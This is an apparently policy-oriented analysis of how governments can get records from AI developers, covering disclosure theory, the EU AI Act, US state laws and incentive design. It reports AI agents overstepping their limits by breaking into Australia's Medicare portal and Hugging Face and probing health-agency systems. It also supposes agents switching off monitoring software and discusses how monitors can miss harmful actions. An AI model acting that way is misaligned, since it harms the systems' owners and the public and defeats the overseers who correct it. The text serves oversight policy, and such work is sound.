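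The whole sequence took 92 days, and OpenAI had not told the government for 83 of them. OpenAI found the intrusion only because it was reviewing billions of past agent runs, a search it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Without the Hugging Face incident, the Medicare intrusion might never have been discovered. Services Australia had its own evidence, because the agent had run commands and left a file on the agency's server. But the agency seems not to have noticed, and its logs might not have shown that the intruder was an AI model.

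OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That defence is weaker because OpenAI's first account was unreliable. Its email of 10 September said it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A short warning in August, marked as provisional, would have let Services Australia start repairing the portal about a month earlier.

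OpenAI also sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, although it had a route to senior ministers. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in when they met. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

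The government's first public account also changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles said the agents' contacts with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal". But OpenAI later said that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. As with Hugging Face, the full account had to come from OpenAI's records.

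The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review of the incident. The department's *Terms of Reference* covered, among other things, what AI companies should have to report and share. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty yet.

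The government did not publish the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested national security was the reason. The emails and texts are therefore better public evidence about the delays than the review, and they became public only because a senator asked for them.

### How well safeguards and monitors work

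OpenAI might have caught the agent in June if it had checked each action before the agent carried it out. Anthropic has published some figures on a system that does this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automatic monitor checked every action first. That month, the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000.

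An outsider cannot tell from the published block rate whether the agents behaved well. If the monitor caught every harmful action and blocked nothing else, one action in 47,000 was harmful. If it caught only a tenth of the harmful actions, the true rate was one in 4,700. If many of the blocked actions were harmless, the true rate could be lower than one in 47,000. To find out, somebody has to insert actions known to be harmful, count how many the monitor stops, and check a sample of the blocked actions by hand. Anthropic can do that, but a government would need the company's permission and help.

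The wording of a request also matters. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, but only about 50 of these reach a person. If a government asked for every case that staff had investigated, the company could truthfully hand over about 50 transcripts a week and leave out nearly everything the system had flagged.

Officials can test products on sale more independently, because they can attack the public version themselves. If a trick makes the model give instructions for a weapon, they have found a real weakness. But they cannot tell how many customers have used the trick, or whether the developer noticed and closed those accounts. CAISI published a paper in 2026 on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. For any government, a large part of the problem is that only the developer can see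 real traffic.

### How much of its own research a developer has automated

If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, new models may arrive faster than governments expect. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. In September, Anthropic published an internal measure of this, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. By this measure, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February.

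The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put more than 90 percent of the work at AL3 or above and none at AL5.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

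Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The headline figure could be quite sensitive to the judge. About 64 percent of the work is at AL3, just below the line for "leads". Suppose that the rating model wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4. If T is the true percentage at AL4, then

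26 = T + 0.1 × (90 − T)

which gives a T of about 19. A slightly generous judge would thus account for more than a quarter of the reported figure.

The rise since February is harder to explain away. If half of Anthropic's research had been at AL3 that month, the same generous judge would have reported about 5 percent at AL4, but the company reported less than 1 percent. So the increase is probably real, provided that Anthropic rated both months the same way and that much of the work had already reached AL3 by February. An outsider would want to check both conditions.

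To reproduce the index, an outsider would need several things that only Anthropic has. The most important are the work records, which would have to cover February as well as the summer, because a list of July's tasks may leave out work from earlier in the year. The outsider would also need the rating model's exact instructions and the weight of each task in the total. If Claude leads 26 of 100 equally weighted kinds of task, the index is 26, but if those 26 take up only 10 percent of researchers' time, an index weighted by hours would be 10.

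Human raters could then score a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings, and a model from another company could score it too. If all the ratings mostly agreed, the 26 percent figure would be much more credible. For later editions, the outsider would have to keep the task list and the rating model fixed, or rate some old work again whenever either changed. Otherwise research could look more automated only because a new model scored it differently.

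*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index from their own data, with outside validation. That would show whether research is becoming more automated across the industry, but it would not check Anthropic's own figure. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in could check it. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that these evaluators would come from several organisations and get access to systems and data similar to what Anthropic's employees have.

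Anthropic also benefits from a high figure because it advertises Claude as a tool for skilled technical work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, and rapid automation supports his case. A developer that feared regulation would have an incentive to report a low figure, so it is risky to compare companies' figures that nobody outside has checked.

### What people use the models for

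Governments that want to know how AI will affect jobs need to know who uses it and for what. The developers have the most detailed evidence in their users' private conversations with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published research based on these conversations without having staff read them one by one.

Anthropic's Economic Index starts with a sample of conversations with Claude. A model describes what the user wanted in each one, leaving out names and other identifying details. It then matches the request to an entry in a US Labor Department catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. A request to find a fault in a web page, for instance, would count under a software developer's tasks, whatever the user's own occupation. The model also records whether the user handed the job over entirely or worked on it with Claude. Anthropic counts the conversations in each category, drops categories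 too small to publish safely and releases the totals.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers and academic co-authors, used a similar method. Software removed personal details from a sample of messages, and a model sorted them by topic and by whether they concerned work. The researchers saw the categories but not the messages. They checked the sorting by comparing the model's labels with people's labels on a public set of conversations. They used a closed computing environment to link some users to information about their jobs, and it released only totals for groups of at least 100 people. The study covered ChatGPT's consumer plans but not the versions sold to companies.

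An outside statistician can recombine the published totals but cannot redo the classification without the conversations. If the model tends to count students' exercises as professional programming, the error will be in every table and nobody outside the company can correct it. Anthropic has made its dataset openly available, which helps outsiders answer questions the company did not think to ask but does not help them correct this kind of error.

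The breakdown by category also depends on which product the company samples. According to Anthropic (2026), conversations on its website, Claude.ai, come from consumers, while traffic through its API (the connection other software uses to reach the model) comes mostly from businesses. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, which covers an earlier edition, reports that coding made up 44 percent of API traffic and 36 percent of use on Claude.ai. Nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated. In the first edition, by contrast, users handed over the whole task in 43 percent of cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Firms that reach Claude through another company's cloud service do not appear in data from Anthropic's own API.

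### Why one company's users are not a sample of the economy

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a sample of American firms whether they have recently used AI in their business. The share that said yes rose from 18 percent in November 2025 to 22 percent in July 2026.

Those figures may seem low given the attention paid to AI, but they do not contradict the developers' data, because the two measure different things. The Census Bureau counts firms, so a shop that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts as much as a software company whose agents write code constantly. A developer counts conversations or requests, so the software company may outweigh thousands of shops. If firms that already use AI started using far more of it, the use recorded by a developer could grow several times over while the Census figure hardly moved.

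The survey also has errors, because the manager who fills it in may not know that employees use chatbots, or that a program the firm has used for years now contains a language model. But the Census Bureau chooses which firms to ask, and its sample includes firms that do not use AI. A developer has no record of those firms. Anthropic can tell a government what share of Claude conversations concern accounting, but not what share of accountants use AI.

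People who do different work also tend to choose different assistants. In the first edition of Anthropic's index, 37.2 percent of queries concerned computing and mathematical work. Axios noted at the time that this could reflect Claude's popularity among programmers. In OpenAI's 2025 study, only about 4 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. The two studies used different categories, which may explain some of this ninefold difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. An official who had only one of the studies would badly misjudge how people use AI.

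Usage data also overrepresents some places. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country whose two shares are equal scores 1. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, and scores rose strongly with national income. Within the United States, Washington DC scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the groups it underrepresents. They could restore India's share by counting each Indian conversation about 3.7 times (1 divided by 0.27). But the extra weight would go to Indians who already use Claude, who are probably richer and more technical than most Indians. The correction works only if users resemble the non-users they represent, and with a new technology they usually do not.

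Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up with the technology. A statistics office could help by combining survey data with developers' usage data. It already has a register of firms with their industry, size and location. If several developers supplied monthly totals for each business customer, the office could match the customers to its register and calculate AI use by type of firm. The survey would cover the firms that use no AI. The office could then tell, for example, whether growth came from new users or from heavier use by existing ones, which neither source can show alone. One developer's data would not be enough, because a firm that switched from Claude to ChatGPT would look as if it had stopped using AI.

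## Choosing between request, purchase, bargain and legal demand

A government that has listed the records it needs can try to get them in four ways. It can make a *request*, which the holder may refuse without penalty. It can *purchase* the data under a contract. It can offer a *bargain*, such as expert help with testing in return for regular reports. Or it can compel the holder with a *legal demand*. The four overlap in practice, since a friendly letter from an agency that could send a subpoena puts more pressure on the holder than a simple request would.

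### How each instrument works and fails

Requests are fast and need no legal basis. They also suit officials who do not yet know what to ask, because a willing engineer can answer follow-up questions and mention records unknown outside the company. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which wanted to know whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine. Its laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters almost round the clock and learned nothing useful. The agency's head, David Kessler, soon found much better information inside the industry. But organisations are most likely to grant requests for data that make them look good, which are usually the data the government needs least.

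A purchase gives the holder a reason to deliver on time, and the buyer can specify the format and frequency. It works best for data that are already a product, such as payroll records. When a purchase fails, the cause tends to be a detail of the contract. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly signed an AI product licence forbidding any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute, which suggests that it had more bargaining power than it thought.

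Government buyers have even more power. Under a 2024 White House memo, US agencies had to require AI vendors by contract to test their systems and hand over the results, including results from red-teaming (organised attempts to make a system misbehave). The Trump administration rescinded the memo in 2025, though under its own guidance agencies should still keep their right to test what they buy. Even a good contract covers only the product being sold. If a test result could stop a release, the developer will not sell that result for less than the release is worth.

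In a bargain, the holder keeps supplying data because it keeps getting something in return, so the arrangement can last for years without anyone going to court. It weakens when the holder no longer wants what the government offers, or when the government is unwilling to withhold it. For example, a ministry that relies on a company's AI system will find it hard to end its dealings with the company over a late report.

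Only a legal demand can get data from an unwilling holder. It also treats competitors alike, so companies are not put at a disadvantage for being more open. However, Coglianese and colleagues point out that an agency can demand only what the legislature has authorised, that it must know what to ask for, and that companies can resist or evade. Kessler's agency, for example, had no general subpoena power to use against the tobacco companies. Companies that do comply rarely supply more than what was requested.

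The table compares typical cases, and a well-designed instrument can do better than its row suggests.

| | Speed | Completeness | Candour | Cost to the government | Legal durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Hours to weeks | Poor for unfavourable data | High if the holder is willing | Staff time | None |
| Purchase | Weeks or months to agree, then regular | Good for what the contract lists | Low outside the contract | The price, for as long as the need lasts | Until the contract ends |
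| Bargain | Months to negotiate | Depends on how much the holder wants the offer | Fairly high while both sides gain | Whatever the government gives up | As long as the offer is attractive |
| Legal demand | Years to legislate, then weeks for each demand unless the holder sues | Good for records that officials can name | Low, because lawyers draft the answers | Expert staff, litigation and some goodwill | High for a statute, low for an executive order |

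### When silence gives the holder away

Economic theory gives a reason to think that governments need little compulsion to obtain data. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) argue that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so, because buyers take silence as a bad sign.

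Suppose AI developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, where 100 is safest, and a regulator treats each developer according to its best estimate of that developer's score. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would estimate 50 for all of them, so any developer above 50 would gain by publishing its score. Once those developers had published, the silent ones would average 25, so any above 25 would gain by publishing too. This would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain, and the regulator would have learned every score without demanding any.

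The argument needs disclosure to be free. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that with a cost the process stops early. Suppose that disclosure costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, because of the staff time or the risk that a competitor sees the results. Let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent. If it discloses, it gets t − 10. If it stays silent, the regulator gives it the average of all silent developers, whose scores run from 0 to t, so it gets t/2. Then

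t − 10 = t/2

and t is 20. A developer with a score of 30 discloses, because 20 is better than the silent average of 10. One with a score of 15 would get only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent. The regulator knows that the silent developers average 10 but cannot tell a 2 from a 19, and these are the companies it has most reason to worry about.

When scores are evenly spread, the score below which developers stay silent is always twice the loss they expect from disclosing. If they feared leaks enough to put that loss at 25 points, half of them would stay silent. Halving the loss halves the silent group, so better protection of secrets can bring out some of the scores that would otherwise take a legal demand. It cannot bring out all of them, because developers with the worst scores stay silent if they expect any loss at all.

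Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), identified another excuse for silence, which is that the company may not have the data. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but only half of the developers have run the safety test and the others cannot prove that they have not. A silent developer may then be hiding a bad score or may have no score. Out of 200 developers, 100 have no score and would average 50 if they ran the test. Of the 100 that have one, those below t stay silent and average t/2. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is therefore

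(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

A developer is indifferent between disclosing its score and staying silent when the score equals this estimate, at about 41. Developers with lower scores can stay silent and be mistaken for those that never ran the test. Even if nine in ten developers had run the test, those scoring below 24 would still stay silent.

A government can easily remove this excuse by making developers list the tests they have run, without the results. Once officials know that a result exists, a refusal to show it counts against the company again. But the list could discourage testing. Coglianese and colleagues note that a company benefits from not knowing something when knowing it would bring pressure to make costly changes. For the most important risks, the law would have to require the test as well as the list.

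The theory also assumes that the audience is suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player saw a number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. The second player guessed too high when the first stayed silent, so the first player earned more by hiding low numbers.

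Alan Mathios found something similar in shops, in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000). Before the United States required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings showed their fat content and most of the fattier ones did not. After the labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so many shoppers had evidently not inferred from a missing label that a dressing was high in fat. Regulators should be more suspicious than shoppers, but officials who want a company to keep cooperating may hesitate to treat its silence as an admission.

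A regulator cannot tell from silence alone why an AI developer has withheld a test result, because developers have several audiences with different preferences. A high score on a hacking test may attract customers who want a capable model and alarm the officials who would have to defend against it. A developer that withholds its score may therefore be hiding a danger from the government or a weakness from its customers.

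### Why companies in an industry stay silent together

In the examples above, each developer's disclosure affects only that developer. Coglianese and colleagues consider a harder case, in which one company's information lets the government regulate the whole industry. They write in *Securing Truth for Power*, an earlier version of the work, that a company cannot take back information it has disclosed. All the companies therefore want every company to stay silent.

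Suppose two AI developers both know that their agents sometimes switch off monitoring software. If regulators found out, they would require a fix that costs each company $10 million, so neither company has a reason to tell them. But if one developer has already built the fix, the requirement would cost it almost nothing and cost its rival $10 million, so it may gain by telling regulators. The paper advises regulators to find such differences between companies, exploit them and create them where necessary.

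The company that speaks also has to fear retaliation from the others, so Coglianese and colleagues argue that these strategies work best through informal and less visible contact, and that complete openness about a regulator's dealings would reduce what it learns. They acknowledge the usual objection that private contact can bias officials towards the companies they talk to. This objection is serious in AI, where a handful of developers compete closely. A developer that reports a weakness common to the industry has a commercial reason to exaggerate it, and its rivals cannot correct what it says if the conversation stays private.

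The analysis also mostly assumes that a company either tells the whole truth or stays silent, a simplification acknowledged in the paper. Selective disclosure is likely to be the more common problem with AI developers, because they publish a great deal about their models and choose what to publish.

### Uber's data in Boston and New York

Two American cities sought much the same data from Uber at the same time, one by agreement and the other by law. In January 2015 Uber agreed to give Boston anonymised trip records every three months. Each record contained the trip's distance and the time and ZIP code of its start and end. The city hoped to use the records for traffic and transport planning.

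Uber shared its Boston trip data by ZIP code, which can cover a whole neighbourhood. The city could see that many people travelled from one district to another on a Friday night, but not which junctions they blocked or whether they were going to a station. Adam Vaccaro reported in *Highly touted Boston-Uber partnership has not lived up to hype so far* (2016) that the data were too coarse for much of the planning the city had in mind. Boston did not license Uber, so it had no obvious way to insist on more detail.

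New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission did license the bases that dispatched Uber's cars. In 2014 it ordered them to hand over trip records, and Uber at first refused. In January 2015, the month of the Boston agreement, the commission suspended five of Uber's six bases in the city. Uber then supplied the records, which at first covered only pick-ups. The commission added drop-offs in 2017, over Uber's objection that they would expose passengers' movements. A licence created in 2018 for the largest companies let the commission also collect fares and drivers' pay.

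These records let the city regulate something that had not been its main concern in 2014. James Parrott and Michael Reich used them in *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers* (2018) and found that about 85 percent of drivers earned less than the minimum they proposed, $17.22 an hour after expenses. The commission then set a minimum payment for each trip:

pay = (0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) / utilisation rate

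The utilisation rate is the share of working time that drivers spend with a passenger. At the initial rate of 0.58, a driver earned at least $23 for a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles. The city could not have calculated the rate without records of nearly every trip by every large company.

Mandatory data collection also had drawbacks. Uber and Lyft responded to the pay rule by locking some drivers out of their apps at quiet times, which raised the utilisation rate and lowered the payments they owed. New York also held information that could identify passengers, a risk that Boston's vague records mostly avoided. In 2014 a programmer showed the danger by identifying individual cabs in taxi records that the commission had released with badly disguised licence numbers.

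New York could keep adding to its list of required data as its questions changed, while Boston received what Uber had chosen to offer. The comparison does not prove that compulsion always gets better data, because New York also had an experienced regulator with staff to analyse the records, and Boston might have negotiated finer detail.

### The European Union's powers

The EU has gone furthest in applying this kind of power to AI developers. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model. The office may also test the most powerful models to investigate large-scale risks, and in either case it can ask for source code.

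Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaking the Act's safety rules, giving a misleading answer and refusing access to a model. This is sensible because a company hiding a serious breach might find it cheaper to refuse if the ceiling for refusals were lower. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 percent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

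The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also make the developer switch off the logging of their tests, so that it cannot see what they are looking for. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. On paper, EU officials could examine a model much more thoroughly than American or British testers can under voluntary agreements.

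These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That week, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described their contents to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

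The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI systems that the office supervises, companies have no duty to answer a simple request, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the information, so these requests were legally binding. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering the first.

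By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including some from China, according to the news site Arab48. The Commission had not named the companies or published their answers. Virkkunen also said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Its spokesman described the Commission's contact with OpenAI and Anthropic in similar terms when journalists asked about their models' break-ins (Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026)). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the two companies with the best-known incidents have had to answer a formal demand.

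The powers have gaps. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer must tell the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, so the office may learn that an unreleased model exists. But a company could argue that an experimental system it never means to sell, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, falls outside the definition. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

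A staff shortage may limit the office more than the legal gaps do. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most powerful models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030. An office that receives a developer's weights needs people who can test them and somewhere safe to keep them. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely on companies' statements alone (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)).

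None of these powers would help a statistics office that wanted to know how many accountants use AI, because the Commission may ask only for what it needs to enforce the Act. The EU's Data Act comes closer. Since September 2025 it has let public bodies demand data from private companies in cases of "exceptional need". In a public emergency, they can demand data that they cannot get in time by other means. Outside an emergency, they can demand only non-personal data, for a specific public task set out in law, such as official statistics. They must first have tried other ways to get the data, including offering to buy it at market rates. The holder may then charge its costs plus a reasonable margin.

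A statistics office could in principle use this rule to get monthly totals of AI use by industry, but not to investigate an offence, because the Act excludes that purpose. In November 2025 the Commission proposed limiting the rule to public emergencies, which would make it far less useful for routine statistics.

### American powers and the White House Accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 91, though it briefly had part of one. In 2023 seven leading developers promised to red-team their models, and President Biden then ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of high-risk models share the results, as Ho and colleagues recount. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Most legal compulsion now comes from the states and the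 Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

| Power | Data it reaches | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty under the Defense Production Act | Large training runs, protection of model weights, red-team results | Customers' use; anything after its revocation | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and model reports; summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents | Full transcripts and logs; access to the model; most incidents without injuries | In force since January 2026 |
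| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans; serious incidents, within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FTC investigation | Documents that bear on possible unfair or deceptive conduct | A regular supply of data; risks that involve no breach of the laws it enforces | Confirmed in September 2026 |

California's law is unusual because it covers developers' internal use of their AI models. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

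However, the definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a risk much more likely. The Medicare break-in harmed no one physically and, on OpenAI's account, exposed no medical records. Unless the agent deceived OpenAI in this way, California probably could not have demanded a report on the break-in.

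The FTC can demand a company's internal documents and could compare them with what the company has told the public. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. The investigation could reveal logs that no testing agreement covers. But the FTC looks for past breaches of consumer and competition law, and a company under investigation has good reason to answer through its lawyers, so an investigation is a poor way to get early warning about the next model.

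The day before that report, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. An external auditor could check whether a company's records are complete, which no government tester has been able to do under a voluntary agreement. But the government would benefit only if it saw the auditor's findings, including the bad ones. In October, senators called for mandatory testing instead. That would give officials access to models, but a law that covered only testing would still leave them without developers' logs.

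### Whether compulsion and voluntary supply can coexist

Opponents of compulsion argue that companies will volunteer less once the law sets a minimum. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, made a version of this argument in a book that Coglianese and colleagues cite. He argued that when an agency asks more adversarial questions, the industry gives narrower answers, which help less with the agency's next questions.

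The EU's rules give companies a further reason to be cautious about volunteering documents. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, a company that volunteers a document for a formal case agrees that the Commission may show the document to outside lawyers and experts working for the accused company. Those advisers must keep it confidential, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold it. Even so, a developer that reports a rival cannot count on the discretion that Coglianese and colleagues consider essential.

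So far there is little sign that the Commission's enforcement powers have ended cooperation by developers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and expects more of it after August 2026. It also rewards cooperation. Companies that do not sign its voluntary code of practice may face more requests for information and for access to their models, according to its *General FAQ*, and developers already in close dialogue with it did not receive the August letters. This evidence comes mainly from the Commission, which wants its approach to look successful, and four months is too short to judge. Nobody has published a count of what developers volunteered before and after the powers took effect.

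The evidence is better on what happens without a penalty. From August 2025 EU law required developers to publish a summary of their training data, but for a year the Commission could not fine them. Many companies published little or nothing. According to Euractiv, the letters of August 2026 went to companies that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some of them may not have realised that the law applied to them, but there were more than 30 such companies, and many probably saw no disadvantage in waiting.

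In the United States, companies have volunteered some things without a federal duty to do so. Five leading developers agreed to let CAISI test their models, some of them after Trump had revoked the reporting rule. But this is weak evidence that no threat is needed, because developers still faced state laws, the EU's powers and the possibility of a federal law. Testing also benefits the developer, since government experts may find a flaw that it can fix before release. A developer gains much less from telling a foreign government about a break-in that nobody else has noticed, as in the Medicare case.

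Whether a threat is credible depends on the chance of detection as well as the fine. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has a test result that would delay a launch and cost it $200 million. The maximum EU fine for withholding the result is 3 percent of revenue, or $600 million. A developer that cared only about money would hand over the result only if it thought the chance of a full fine was above one in three. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not change the decision even if detection were certain. Reputation, lawsuits and conscience also influence companies, so developers are more honest than this calculation implies. But an official who does not know a result exists has almost no chance of catching a company that hides it.

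Governments should therefore use legal demands first for short, factual records they can define in advance: which models are in use, which tests the developer has run and which incidents have occurred, each with a deadline. A company can omit these records unnoticed more easily than any others, and they cost fairly little to produce. A list of tests also removes the excuse Dye described. It is much harder to legally compel a company to explain why a model failed a test or what worries the engineers who built it. Officials still have to ask for those explanations, and a company will answer more freely if it gets something in return.

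## What a government can offer in return

A developer that answers officials' questions freely spends staff time and risks having its answers used against it. A government can offer five main things in exchange, each at the public's expense.

| Offer | What the data holder gains | What it costs the public |
|---|---|---|
| Classified knowledge and test expertise | Tests for dangers that its own staff may not legally study | The time of scarce experts, and a higher risk that secrets leak |
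| Protection from penalties or lawsuits | Less to fear from its own reports | Some violations go unpunished, and injured people may lose a claim |
| Entry to a market or site | Sales, or a place to take measurements | A useful product stays off the market if the holder refuses the terms |
| Money or computing power | Help with its costs, or more research | Taxes, and holders that start charging for data they used to give away |
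| Public credibility | Customers who trust a product because officials tested it | Misplaced trust if the test was narrow, and an agency that is reluctant to admit it missed something |

An offer is most persuasive when the holder cannot get the same thing elsewhere. New York could require trip records as a condition of Uber's licence because nobody else could license cars there. The largest AI developers need little public money, since they spend far more on computing than any testing agency does, though a university team might well trade data for computing time. Classified knowledge would be a stronger offer to large developers because they cannot buy it.

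Governments can easily lend developers their credibility for too little in return, because they seem to lose nothing by it. A developer benefits from telling customers that a government tested its model, even if the test lasted a week and covered one danger. A government that allows this claim should at least publish what the test covered.

### The developer's decision

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to send a government regular reports on its AI agents' mistakes. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Let B be the benefit it gets from the arrangement, C the staff cost, q the chance that someone uses the reports against it, and L what it would then lose. If refusing carries no penalty, the developer joins when

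B ≥ C + qL

If C is $2 million, q is 5 percent and L is $100 million, the right-hand side is $2 million + 0.05 × $100 million, so the benefit must be at least $7 million. A use limit that cuts q to 1 percent lowers that minimum to $3 million.

The threat of compulsion can have a similar effect. If q stays at 5 percent but a developer that refuses faces a 30 percent chance of compulsion costing it $10 million, refusal costs $3 million on average. The benefit then has to reach only $4 million instead of $7 million. With both the use limit and the threat, the developer would join even if the benefit were zero.

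Fear accounts for $5 million of the original $7 million price, so a credible use limit is worth more to this developer than full payment of its staff costs. The price depends on the developer's own estimate of q, whatever the officials at the testing body intend. If the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in March 2026 led the developer to put q at 10 percent, the price would rise to $12 million.

What the public gives up depends on how the government lowers q. Storing the reports more securely costs money but doesn't weaken enforcement. Promising not to punish what the reports reveal weakens enforcement only where the developer would have reported anyway, for example because the law required it. If the developer would otherwise have refused, officials would have had no reports to act on. A use limit should therefore cover only reports that go beyond existing legal duties.

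Immunity is a larger concession by the public, because it rules out a penalty even when officials discover the violation by other means. It can also weaken a developer's incentive to monitor its agents well. Suppose inspectors have a 5 percent chance of catching a developer that monitors poorly, and the penalty is $100 million. Good monitoring costs $3 million, which is less than the expected penalty of $5 million, so the developer pays for it. If reporting its own failures cuts the chance of a penalty to 1 percent, the expected penalty falls to $1 million and poor monitoring becomes cheaper.

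### Incident reports in aviation

For fifty years, American aviation has offered protection in exchange for incident reports. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

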